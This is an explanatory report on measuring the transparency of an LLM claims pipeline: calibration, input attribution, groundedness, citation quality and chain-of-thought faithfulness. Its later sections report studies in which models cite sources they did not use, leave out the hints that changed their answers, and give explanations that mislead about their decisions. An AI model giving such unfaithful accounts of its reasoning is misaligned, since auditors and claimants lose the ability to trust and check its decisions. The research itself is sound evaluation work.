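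A trace can't be reconstructed afterwards, so if the insurer turns on full recording in June, it still can't explain a refusal from March. At least for the insurer, there is a fairly easy way out of the catch-22. The same test on 200 past claims that persuades its managers the pipeline works can also produce the first full traces, while volumes are small and storage is cheap. Recording every live claim this way from then on is expensive, so Naik and colleagues suggest basic recording from the start and deeper investigation when a failure occurs.

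The study covered only thirteen people at one company, so it can show that builders use the word in many ways, but not how common each use is. It also leaves out the people these systems affect, such as a claimant who might care about none of these things and want only to know how to appeal.

### A complete record and a readable one

The complete trace of one claim could run to dozens of pages, with the same policy clauses copied into one model call after another. An engineer may find every line useful, but an adjuster who wants to know why the pipeline refused to pay could easily miss the one failed search that explains it. Naik and colleagues warn that detail meant for developers can overwhelm users, while a summary meant for users can hide what an auditor needs.

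Coverage measures only completeness. To measure whether people can understand the record, the insurer has to give it to them and ask questions with known answers, such as which clauses the drafter received or which agent changed the amount. It can then report the share of correct answers and the time people took. Suppose adjusters answer 4 of 10 questions correctly from the raw trace and 8 of 10 from a one-page summary. Coverage is 0.90 in both cases. If the two questions they still miss concern a tool error that the summary left out, a better layout won't help.

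It makes sense to keep the full trace and build summaries from it, with each line linked to the events it describes. If a language model writes the summary, the insurer also has to check the summary against the trace, because it is generated text too.

### Whether reported confidence matches results

A pipeline can also report a confidence estimate for each decision. One builder in the interview study had shown users the model's confidence estimate for each reply, and had considered letting them hide replies below a chosen level. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that decisions with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

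The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts decisions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of decisions that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b, N is the total number of decisions, acc_b is the share of decisions in the bin that were right, and conf_b is their average confidence. The sum runs over all the bins, and bins with more decisions count for more.

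Suppose the pipeline reports a confidence of 0.9 on 100 claims and gets 80 right, then reports 0.6 on the other 100 and gets 60 right:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

The pipeline is overconfident on the claims it is surest about and accurate about the rest. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the error from 1 so that a higher score is better, which would give the insurer a score of 0.95.

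A pipeline that gets 70% of claims right and reports a confidence of 0.7 on every one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but an adjuster couldn't use those confidences to decide which letters to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. They add the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. The table gives the Brier score in its original form, where lower is better, and ties count as half in the discrimination figures.

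| What the pipeline reports | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half the claims, 0.6 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 on every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The second pipeline has the better ECE, but with the first, the insurer could send the 100 less certain claims to adjusters, who would see 40 of the 60 wrong decisions. The other 20 would still go out with a confidence of 0.9.

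Calibration and discrimination don't always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents built on 15 models to rate their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

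ECE also depends on how the evaluator bins the claims. With ten bins of 20 claims each, all with confidences close to 0.7, a perfectly calibrated pipeline would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance alone, which is worse than the insurer's 0.05 with two bins. Very wide bins can make ECE too low, because overconfidence on some claims can cancel underconfidence on others. Evaluators should therefore report the number of bins with the score.

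Mistakes in the answer key also worsen the pipeline's scores. When Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 customer-service tasks with known errors from a set of 50, calibration was among the scores that improved most, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. If the adjusters were wrong about 5 of the 20 apparent errors in the insurer's high-confidence group, the true ECE would be 0.025, half the reported figure.

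With three agents, the insurer must also record which agent produced each confidence estimate. A drafter's reported confidence of 0.9 applies to its own draft, which the reviewer may then rewrite. Raza and colleagues describe a test setup for a single agent that collects a confidence estimate at each decision point. If the insurer did the same for all three agents, it would need one more field in the trace to identify the agent.

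### Calibration as a stand-in for transparency

The framework that Raza and colleagues published in September 2026 defines transparency broadly, to include clear documentation, trustworthy confidence and explanations that people can understand. But its only transparency measure for a single model's output is ECE, which the evaluator computes on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues classify ECE as a measure of predictability, along with discrimination and the Brier score, because it helps users decide when to rely on an agent and when to check its work.

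Calibration is arguably a form of transparency, because a confidence figure is information that a system gives its users about itself, and a misleading figure leaves them worse informed than none. But a well-calibrated model can come from a developer that discloses nothing about its training, and it can run in a pipeline that keeps no trace. Under the framework's rules, the calibration result is "not applicable" if a supplier doesn't return token probabilities and the evaluator has no procedure for asking the model to state its confidence. If calibration counted as transparency, a supplier that had published everything about its model could therefore have a blank under transparency.

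Raza and colleagues do measure some of what is missing, but under other headings. They put the completeness of documentation and the reproducibility of an agent's runs under governance, and checks of whether sources support an output under safety. Someone who reads only the transparency line of the profile will miss these measures and learn how well a model's confidence matched its answers on a general-knowledge test. That result is weak evidence even about how reliable the model's confidence is on insurance claims.

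"Predictability" is a better label than "transparency" for expected calibration error (ECE). An insurer that reports an ECE of 0.05 as its transparency score could still be unable to tell a claimant which clauses the drafter received as input.

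## Measuring whether outputs can be traced to inputs and sources

A trace shows which claim form and clauses reached the drafter, but not which words led to the refusal or whether the clauses support the letter. Researchers study influence by changing the input and seeing how the output changes, and they check support by comparing the output with its sources.

### Scoring the words of the input

Input attribution scores each word or phrase of the input by its influence on the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several families of methods. Some delete or replace words and record how the output changes. Others use the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, or its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word.

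LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are the historical starting points for scoring how much each input word affects a model's output. LIME makes many copies of the input with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which words are present, and each word's weight is its score. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It scores a word by how much the output changes when that word is added to the ones already present, averaged over every order in which the words could be added.

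Suppose an engineer makes the drafter answer the flooded-kitchen claim with one word, "pay" or "refuse", and reads off the probability of "refuse".

| Text the drafter receives | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| The whole claim | 0.90 |
| The claim without "reported nine weeks later" | 0.65 |
| The claim without "slow drip under the sink" | 0.70 |
| The claim without either phrase | 0.35 |
| Only the two phrases | 0.80 |

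Adding the phrase about lateness raises the probability by 0.35 if the phrase about the drip is absent and by 0.25 if it is present, so the lateness phrase has a Shapley value of 0.30, the average of the two. The same calculation gives the drip phrase 0.25. The two values add up to 0.55, the difference in probability between including both phrases and including neither. Deleting one phrase at a time would give scores of 0.25 and 0.20, which leaves some of the joint effect unassigned. A claim with 20 phrases has over a million possible combinations, so in practice SHAP has to estimate the average from a sample.

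### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Different attribution methods often highlight different input words for the same output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on short biographies that a model wrote from lists of facts. In only 12% of cases was the fact ranked highest by one attention-based method also among the top choices of a method that removes facts one at a time. The highlights themselves therefore have to be tested.

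*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, established two such tests. Comprehensiveness is how far the output's probability falls when the tester removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when she keeps only those words. If the method highlights the two phrases in the table:

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

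High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words were nearly enough on their own. Some papers reverse these directions. Rezaee and colleagues report how much of the output survives each change, so they want sufficiency to be high and comprehensiveness to be low. They then subtract comprehensiveness from sufficiency. With the probabilities above, this gives 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, the same result as subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness under the original definitions (0.55 − 0.10).

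A method could do well on both tests by highlighting the entire claim, so comparisons are fair only between highlights of the same length. Even then, 0.55 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If removing any two other phrases of similar length lowered the probability to about 0.40, the highlighted ones would be barely better than a random choice.

### What deletion does to the text

No claimant would send the insurer only two phrases. When the drafter receives such a fragment, its probabilities may change because the text is unusual, and the tester can't easily separate that effect from the effect of losing evidence.

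Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared each set of highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size and reported a win rate, the share of random sets that the highlights beat. They tested each set in two ways, first by deleting all the other words and then by replacing them with words from other texts. In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the highlights are "gorgeous" and "seductive". The win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

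Across seven language models and four classification tasks, win rates under the two procedures differed by up to 44 percentage points. The largest difference came from a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence implies another, where attention-based highlights won 86% of comparisons under deletion and 43% under replacement. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than replacement on short texts, but for most models it gave lower ones on long film reviews. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, the highlights did worse than random words under deletion. Most of these combinations used gradients, which often picked out words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. In three models, Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between win rates and how closely the highlights matched the evidence people had marked. An adjuster's approval of the highlighted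 words is therefore poor evidence that they mattered to the drafter.

Instead of cutting words, "soft" tests blank out each word's internal representation at random, with a probability that depends on the word's attribution score, and measure how far the next-token probabilities shift. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that the soft sufficiency test tends to favor methods that give higher scores, because it keeps more words for them. Suppose one method scores four words 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically and in the same proportions, but the test keeps two words on average for the first method and one for the second.

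Their correction raises every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. In this example, a power of about 0.48 would raise the second method's expected number to two. After the correction, the gradient-based method that Huang and Chan propose did well on comprehensiveness with Llama and Mistral models, but no method dominated on sufficiency. *DePass* (2025) similarly reports that, in its own masking tests, most methods find the few words that are enough for the answer, so their sufficiency scores differ little. The soft tests need access to the model's internals, so the insurer could run them only on an open-weight model.

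### Long answers and missing probabilities

The drafter normally writes a letter, and a letter has no single label whose probability can fall. One solution is to hold the original letter fixed and ask how likely the model is to write it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens:

score = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the input, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. The logarithm avoids very small numbers. For example, a 200-token letter whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability below one in a billion.

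*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole sentences. Its tests delete the input sentences with the highest attribution scores first and measure how quickly the original output becomes improbable. On two sets of questions with two open-weight models, its graph-based approach beat the attribution methods it builds on in all 40 comparisons. However, the tests measure the probability of the exact original wording, so if deleting a sentence makes the drafter write "decline" instead of "refuse", the result changes even though the decision is the same.

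Many services don't return the probability of a given text, so Rezaee and colleagues use only the text itself. They remove the selected sentences from the prompt, run the model again, and use a second model to check whether the new answer still implies the original sentence. This works with any service, but it is less reliable when the model learned the same information in training. The drafter was probably trained on hundreds of policies that exclude gradual leaks, so it might mention the exclusion even after the engineer has removed the clause.

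To avoid repeated queries, they also trained a small network on a model's prompts and answers to predict which prompt sentences influenced a given output sentence. For GPT-4o mini on open-ended questions, the network's top sentence was among the leading choices of five language models between 64% and 75% of the time. These figures measure agreement about which sentences look relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

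In a pipeline with document search, the natural unit is the document. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove one document at a time, generate the answer again and combine two changes:

influence = 0.8 × change in words + 0.2 × change in citations

Each change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new sets, where overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two sets combined. Suppose the engineer removes one clause. The old and new letters together use 200 different words, 150 of which appear in both, so the change in words is 1 − 150/200 = 0.25. The old letter cites clauses A and B and the new one cites A and C, so the change in citations is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The influence is about 0.33.

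Faizan and Alharthi ran the removal test on a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. One of the cited documents had only a weak influence on the output, while seven uncited documents changed it. The result is suggestive, but their cut-off for an influential document is normally the median score, so at least half the documents will usually count as influential whatever the model does. They left the test out of their main evaluation of 7,405 questions because, with ten documents per question, it needs eleven runs per question instead of one.

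As with replaying a claim, the insurer needs a baseline from unchanged reruns. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used such a baseline when it removed one news article at a time from 354 forecasting prompts. If unchanged reruns of the letter already produce an average influence of 0.30, a score of 0.33 for a clause is almost no evidence that the clause affected the output.

### The share of statements that the sources support

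Groundedness avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns only the finished text. The evaluator splits an answer into separate statements, checks each one against the supplied sources, and takes the share that the sources support. The insurer's 200 letters contain 1,600 statements, of which the clauses and claim forms support 1,200:

groundedness = 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75

Faizan and Alharthi describe two tools for checking outputs against sources. FActScore breaks a long text into small factual claims and checks each against a knowledge source. RAGAS includes a score, called faithfulness, for how well the sources support the output. Either a person or a judge model can do the checking, and the judge's errors affect the score.

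As with trace coverage, the average doesn't show how the unsupported statements are distributed across letters. The 400 unsupported statements could be spread evenly, two to a letter, or they could make up the whole of 50 letters and leave the other 150 fully supported. The insurer should therefore also report the share of fully supported letters, which would be zero in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

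Padding the letters with supported statements raises the groundedness score. If an engineer tells the drafter to copy two sentences of policy wording into each letter, the letters gain 400 supported statements and groundedness rises to 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80, but the same 400 unsupported statements remain. The score also depends on how sentences are split into statements. "We refuse this claim because the leak was gradual and you reported it late" could count as one statement or three, so one unsupported part could make the whole sentence count as unsupported, or only a third of it.

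A supported statement may also be false, for instance if the retriever returned last year's policy. A letter can also be fully grounded in its sources but omit the clause that entitles the claimant to payment. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) measures such omissions by listing the relevant statements in the sources and calculating the share that the answer covers. The paper calls this comprehensiveness, but it is unrelated to the measure of the same name that involves deleting words. If the clauses contain ten points relevant to the flood and the letter mentions six, coverage is 0.6, even if all six are correct.

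### Citation precision and recall

Groundedness counts support from anywhere in the supplied sources, but a reader checking a letter needs each citation to point to the right source. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), citation recall is the percentage of sentences fully supported by their cited passages, and citation precision is the percentage of citations that help support their sentence.

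Suppose the 200 letters contain 800 sentences and 500 citations. The cited clauses fully support 400 of the sentences, and 425 of the citations help:

recall = 400 / 800 = 0.50

precision = 425 / 500 = 0.85

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the insurer, this is about 0.63. Low recall here may be less serious than it looks, because a sentence such as "We are sorry to hear about your kitchen" doesn't need a citation. An answer can also have high precision while leaving its key claim uncited. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a question about how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer cites sources for the word "novel" and for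 the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months".

Studies also define citation precision differently. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored GPT-3.5's citations under two definitions. Precision was 39.5% under the definition from ALCE, a common citation benchmark, and 72.3% under the paper's own. Recall changed little, from 23.7% to 26.1%. An insurer that compares suppliers on published precision figures has to check that they used the same definition.

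Citation quality is also fairly separate from answer correctness. Faizan and Alharthi's system matched the expected answer on 54% of questions but scored 72% for citing the expected documents. When *VeriCite* (2025) removed the step that checks whether sources support each statement, citation quality fell sharply but answer correctness hardly changed.

### Why a correct citation may still be unfaithful

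Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Citation precision and recall measure only support. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory, look through its documents for one that agrees, and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct and useful for checking the fact, but it misrepresents where the answer came from.

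Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for support afterwards. The usual scores reveal little about whether a system did this, as *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) shows. In its evaluation, the citations were removed from answers by Llama 3.1 70B, and a much smaller model, Granite 3.2 8B with an add-on trained for citations, inserted new ones. The smaller model had no part in writing the answers, but its citations got an F1 of 59.8, against 59.7 for Llama's own.

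Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, for citations added after the fact. They had the model answer questions from five retrieved passages, then copied a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and ran the model again. The added words gave no facts, so a model that cites what it used should ignore them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding four words at a time. The table gives the share of cases in which each model cited the altered passage. The Qwen figures cover three sets of questions based on Wikipedia.

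| Passage that received the planted words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited before | 57% | 9–15% |
| Cited before for another statement | 55% | 13–20% |
| Taken from elsewhere | 12% | 4–11% |

The gap between the columns may not mean that Qwen is more faithful, because the models and the counting rules both differ. Wallat and colleagues had no control without planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan showed that this omission matters most in the middle row. An evaluator who counts any citation of the altered passage will find one in every case before planting anything, because she chose the passage for having a citation. The Qwen figures in that row count only citations for the copied statement, and they come from few questions. Command R+ also drafted an answer without citations before producing one with them, which may encourage the behaviour.

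The top row is more reliable because only the planted words changed. Across the three Wikipedia sets, 145 of 1,123 citations (about 13%) moved to the altered passage. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the actor's role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. On a fourth set of questions, based on web pages, the rate was only 3%, so a single figure can't describe a model in general.

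Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment could detect a change of about 7 points, so it might have missed smaller improvements. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves. Still, the training reward never depended on the citations, so there was little reason to expect them to become more faithful.

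Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing the altered passage might be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words do appear there. They didn't inspect the cases by hand to see how often this applies. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory and then chooses its source carefully would ignore the planted words and pass. The 13% is best read as evidence that these citations partly track matching words, not as an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful.

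Even layout affects what gets cited. *CITECHOICE* (2026) turned 113 prose passages into bulleted lists without changing a word, and this shifted citation rates by 6.7 percentage points.

### Removing or rewriting the cited source

A more direct test is to remove the cited source. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) did this with an agent that explores a network of linked facts about people, films and other subjects. The agent visited about twelve items per question and cited about two. They excluded questions that the model could answer from memory, which left 25.

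| What the agent could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything | 19 of 25 |
| Everything except the cited items | 9 of 25 |
| Everything except an equal number of random uncited items | 21 of 25 |
| Only the cited items | 17 of 25 |
| Everything except items it visited but didn't cite | 17 of 25 |

This test again measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but uses accuracy instead of probability. Removing the cited items lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, and keeping only those items lowered it by 8. Removing random items did not lower accuracy, so the cited items clearly mattered. It is harder to tell from this agent whether the uncited items mattered, because the 8-point drop is only two questions in 25 and could easily be chance. But two variants with stricter citation rules must have depended on material they did not cite, because their accuracy fell from 80% to 28% and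 from 72% to 24% when they could use only what they had cited.

Removing a source can also understate its influence. If both the policy's definitions and its exclusions mention gradual leaks, the insurer can remove either clause without changing the letter, even if the drafter used both.

The insurer can instead rewrite the clause. Under another condition that Wallat and colleagues set out, altering the relevant information in a cited document should change the statement or how the model reaches it. Suppose the policy excludes leaks that last more than 14 days, and the engineer changes this to 30 days in the retrieved text and reruns the claim. If the new letter still gives 14 days and cites the clause, the drafter got the number from somewhere else. If it gives 30, the drafter took the number from the clause, though it may still have refused the claim because of the late report.

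*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that no test of inputs and outputs can show whether a model used a document, since the model can produce identical text from memory. It swaps internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) between runs to find the parts of the model that affect citation. The argument holds for a single letter read on its own. But when the number in the letter changes with the number in the clause, the engineer has good evidence that the drafter used the clause, and she doesn't need access to the model's weights to get it.

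## Testing whether a model's stated reasons match how it decided

Even a letter that draws on the right clause may misstate why the drafter refused the claim. The drafter's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, may also misstate it. The trace will include this text if the supplier returns it.

Adjusters can't tell from reading a model's stated reasons whether they match how it decided (faithfulness), because readers can judge only whether the reasons are plausible. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately when they compared open-weight models with compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits. With compression, 48 people's ratings of how trustworthy and coherent the explanations were fell by up to 8.5%, and scores on faithfulness tests fell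 by up to 3.9%.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. The tester asks the model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that.

The insurer could add a line to each of its 200 test claims, such as "a senior adjuster thinks we should refuse this", always pointing away from the drafter's original decision. Suppose the drafter switches on 40 claims, and its reasoning credits the adjuster's opinion on 14 of them:

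acknowledgement rate = switches that credit the hint / all switches to the hinted answer = 14 / 40 = 0.35

The other 160 claims don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.50. As with replays, the insurer also needs to rerun the claims unchanged as a baseline, because the drafter might have changed some of the 40 decisions without the hint.

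Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models trained to reason at length, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Acknowledgement also depends on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested that model on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints.

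The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A claimant sees only the letter, so the insurer should calculate separate rates for the drafter's reasoning and the letter.

Deciding whether a passage credits a hint takes judgement. When Young used three automated classifiers on the same traces, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A high score can also come from software around the model. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper that uses a second model to check whether an explanation credits the hint. The paper proves that the wrapper scores exactly 1 as long as the second model is right and the first gives the same output every time.

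The hint test also becomes less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less likely to follow planted hints, which leaves fewer changed answers to score (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*). Good results with hints also may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 points on general benchmark questions.

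Ideally, models would mention a hint more often when it had more influence on their internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested for this correlation in 32 traces by copying internal activations between runs. The correlation was near zero (0.006), but the researchers treat the result as inconclusive because the sample was small and selected for large internal effects.

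### Corrupting the chain of thought

If the drafter needs its reasoning to reach a decision, damaging the reasoning should change the decision. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests in this table.

| Test | What the tester does to the reasoning | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts it off before the end | The answer changes |
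| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces all of it with an ellipsis | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, therefore use the probability of the original answer:

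score = probability with the full reasoning − probability with the corrupted reasoning

Suppose the drafter gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 after its full reasoning and 0.55 when an ellipsis replaces that reasoning. The filler-token score is the difference, 0.35. For paraphrasing, the best score is zero.

The stated reasons can be true even when the score is low. Some claims fall so plainly under an exclusion that the drafter would refuse them without writing out any reasoning, and the reasoning it does write may still describe the grounds correctly. The reasoning can also be incomplete despite a high score. The drafter might need every step of its reasoning about the leak exclusion, while the late report also makes it more likely to refuse and is never mentioned.

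Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate these possibilities. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they set out three conditions:

sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

necessity: changing C changes A

Corruption tests, which alter the stated reasoning and check whether the answer changes, test only whether the reasoning was necessary for the answer. For a prompt P, stated reasoning C and answer A, H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning, and I(P; A | C) is how much knowing the prompt as well would reduce that uncertainty. If I(P; A | C) is well above zero, something in the prompt affected the answer without passing through the reasoning.

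Even necessity, meaning whether a model needs its stated reasoning to reach its answer, is hard to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its own reasoning, the answer probabilities shifted less for Qwen, so it scored lower on this measure of necessity. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is unreliable on its own. Alternatively, a model may be able to report its influences honestly without needing the report to reach its answer.

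### Unlearning one step at a time

A model may have used the knowledge in a reasoning step even if it didn't need to write the step down. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues test for this by changing the model's weights. They train the model to be unlikely to generate one step, ask the question again without a chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes. They then restore the original weights and repeat this for the next step.

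In the original version, a chain is faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues also use the share of steps:

unlearning score = steps whose removal changes the answer / all steps

If the drafter's reasoning has five steps and unlearning changes the decision for two of them, the score is 0.4, and the original version counts the chain as faithful.

The original version is easier for long chains to pass, because each step is another chance for the answer to change. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) chose settings for one model that left at least 95% of its answers to other questions unchanged after unlearning. If the answer being tested also had a 5% chance of changing by accident at each step, a ten-step chain would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing by accident.

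The method needs the model's weights and a lot of computing time. In extreme cases, one experiment takes more than a week. Sun and colleagues explain that the method also doesn't suit arithmetic or code, because a model can't forget a number or a plus sign in one step without losing it everywhere else. An insurer would therefore have trouble using it to test the steps that calculate payouts.

### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

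CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to score each part of the input twice, once for its influence on the answer and once for its influence on the explanation. It then compares the two sets of scores, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In the flooded-kitchen claim, the late report had a Shapley value of 0.30 for the refusal and the slow drip had 0.25. Suppose their values for the explanation are 0.05 and 0.50:

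CC-SHAP = (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.50) / (0.391 × 0.502) ≈ 0.71

That looks like fairly good agreement, even though the phrase that most influenced the decision had almost no influence on the explanation. A high score also doesn't show that the explanation mentions what influenced it. The late report could strongly influence the explanation by making the drafter describe the leak more harshly, even if the explanation never mentioned the date.

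CC-SHAP requires so many model runs that Sun and colleagues could use it only for evaluation, not training. Its inventors, Parcalabescu and Frank, argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations* that existing faithfulness tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. This fairly describes the hint and corruption tests. Testing for consistency may be enough for the insurer, since an inconsistency between the letter and the decision is already a fault.

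### Predicting decisions on related cases

Instead of asking adjusters to predict new decisions from the reasons for old ones, Mayne and colleagues ask a second model, the predictor. The predictor sees one case, the first model's answer and a related case. It predicts the answer to the related case twice, without and then with the first model's explanation. The measure is normalised simulatability gain:

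gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right about the drafter's decision on 70% of related claims without the letters and on 79% with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the letters remove 30% of the predictor's errors. These accuracies measure only how well the predictor anticipates the drafter's decisions, and they would be the same even if all those decisions were wrong.

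Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including frontier models of late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas in traffic. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from real records and differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd inputs that random edits produce. The table shows six of the models, with accuracy averaged over five predictors. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

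| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

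Explanations helped for all 18 models and removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. But Mayne and colleagues also call 5 to 15% of explanations highly misleading, because every predictor got the related case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. (The 5 to 15% may include some cases that all five predictors would have got wrong without the explanation too.)

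Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the gain depends on a model explaining its own answer. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 0.359 to 0.317 for the GPT-5 models and from 0.350 to 0.332 for the Gemma 3 models. They take the difference, which appeared in all five families, as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This seems right, but the other models' explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain therefore comes from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The insurer should run the same comparison and pay most attention to how much larger the gain is with the drafter's own reasons than with another model's.

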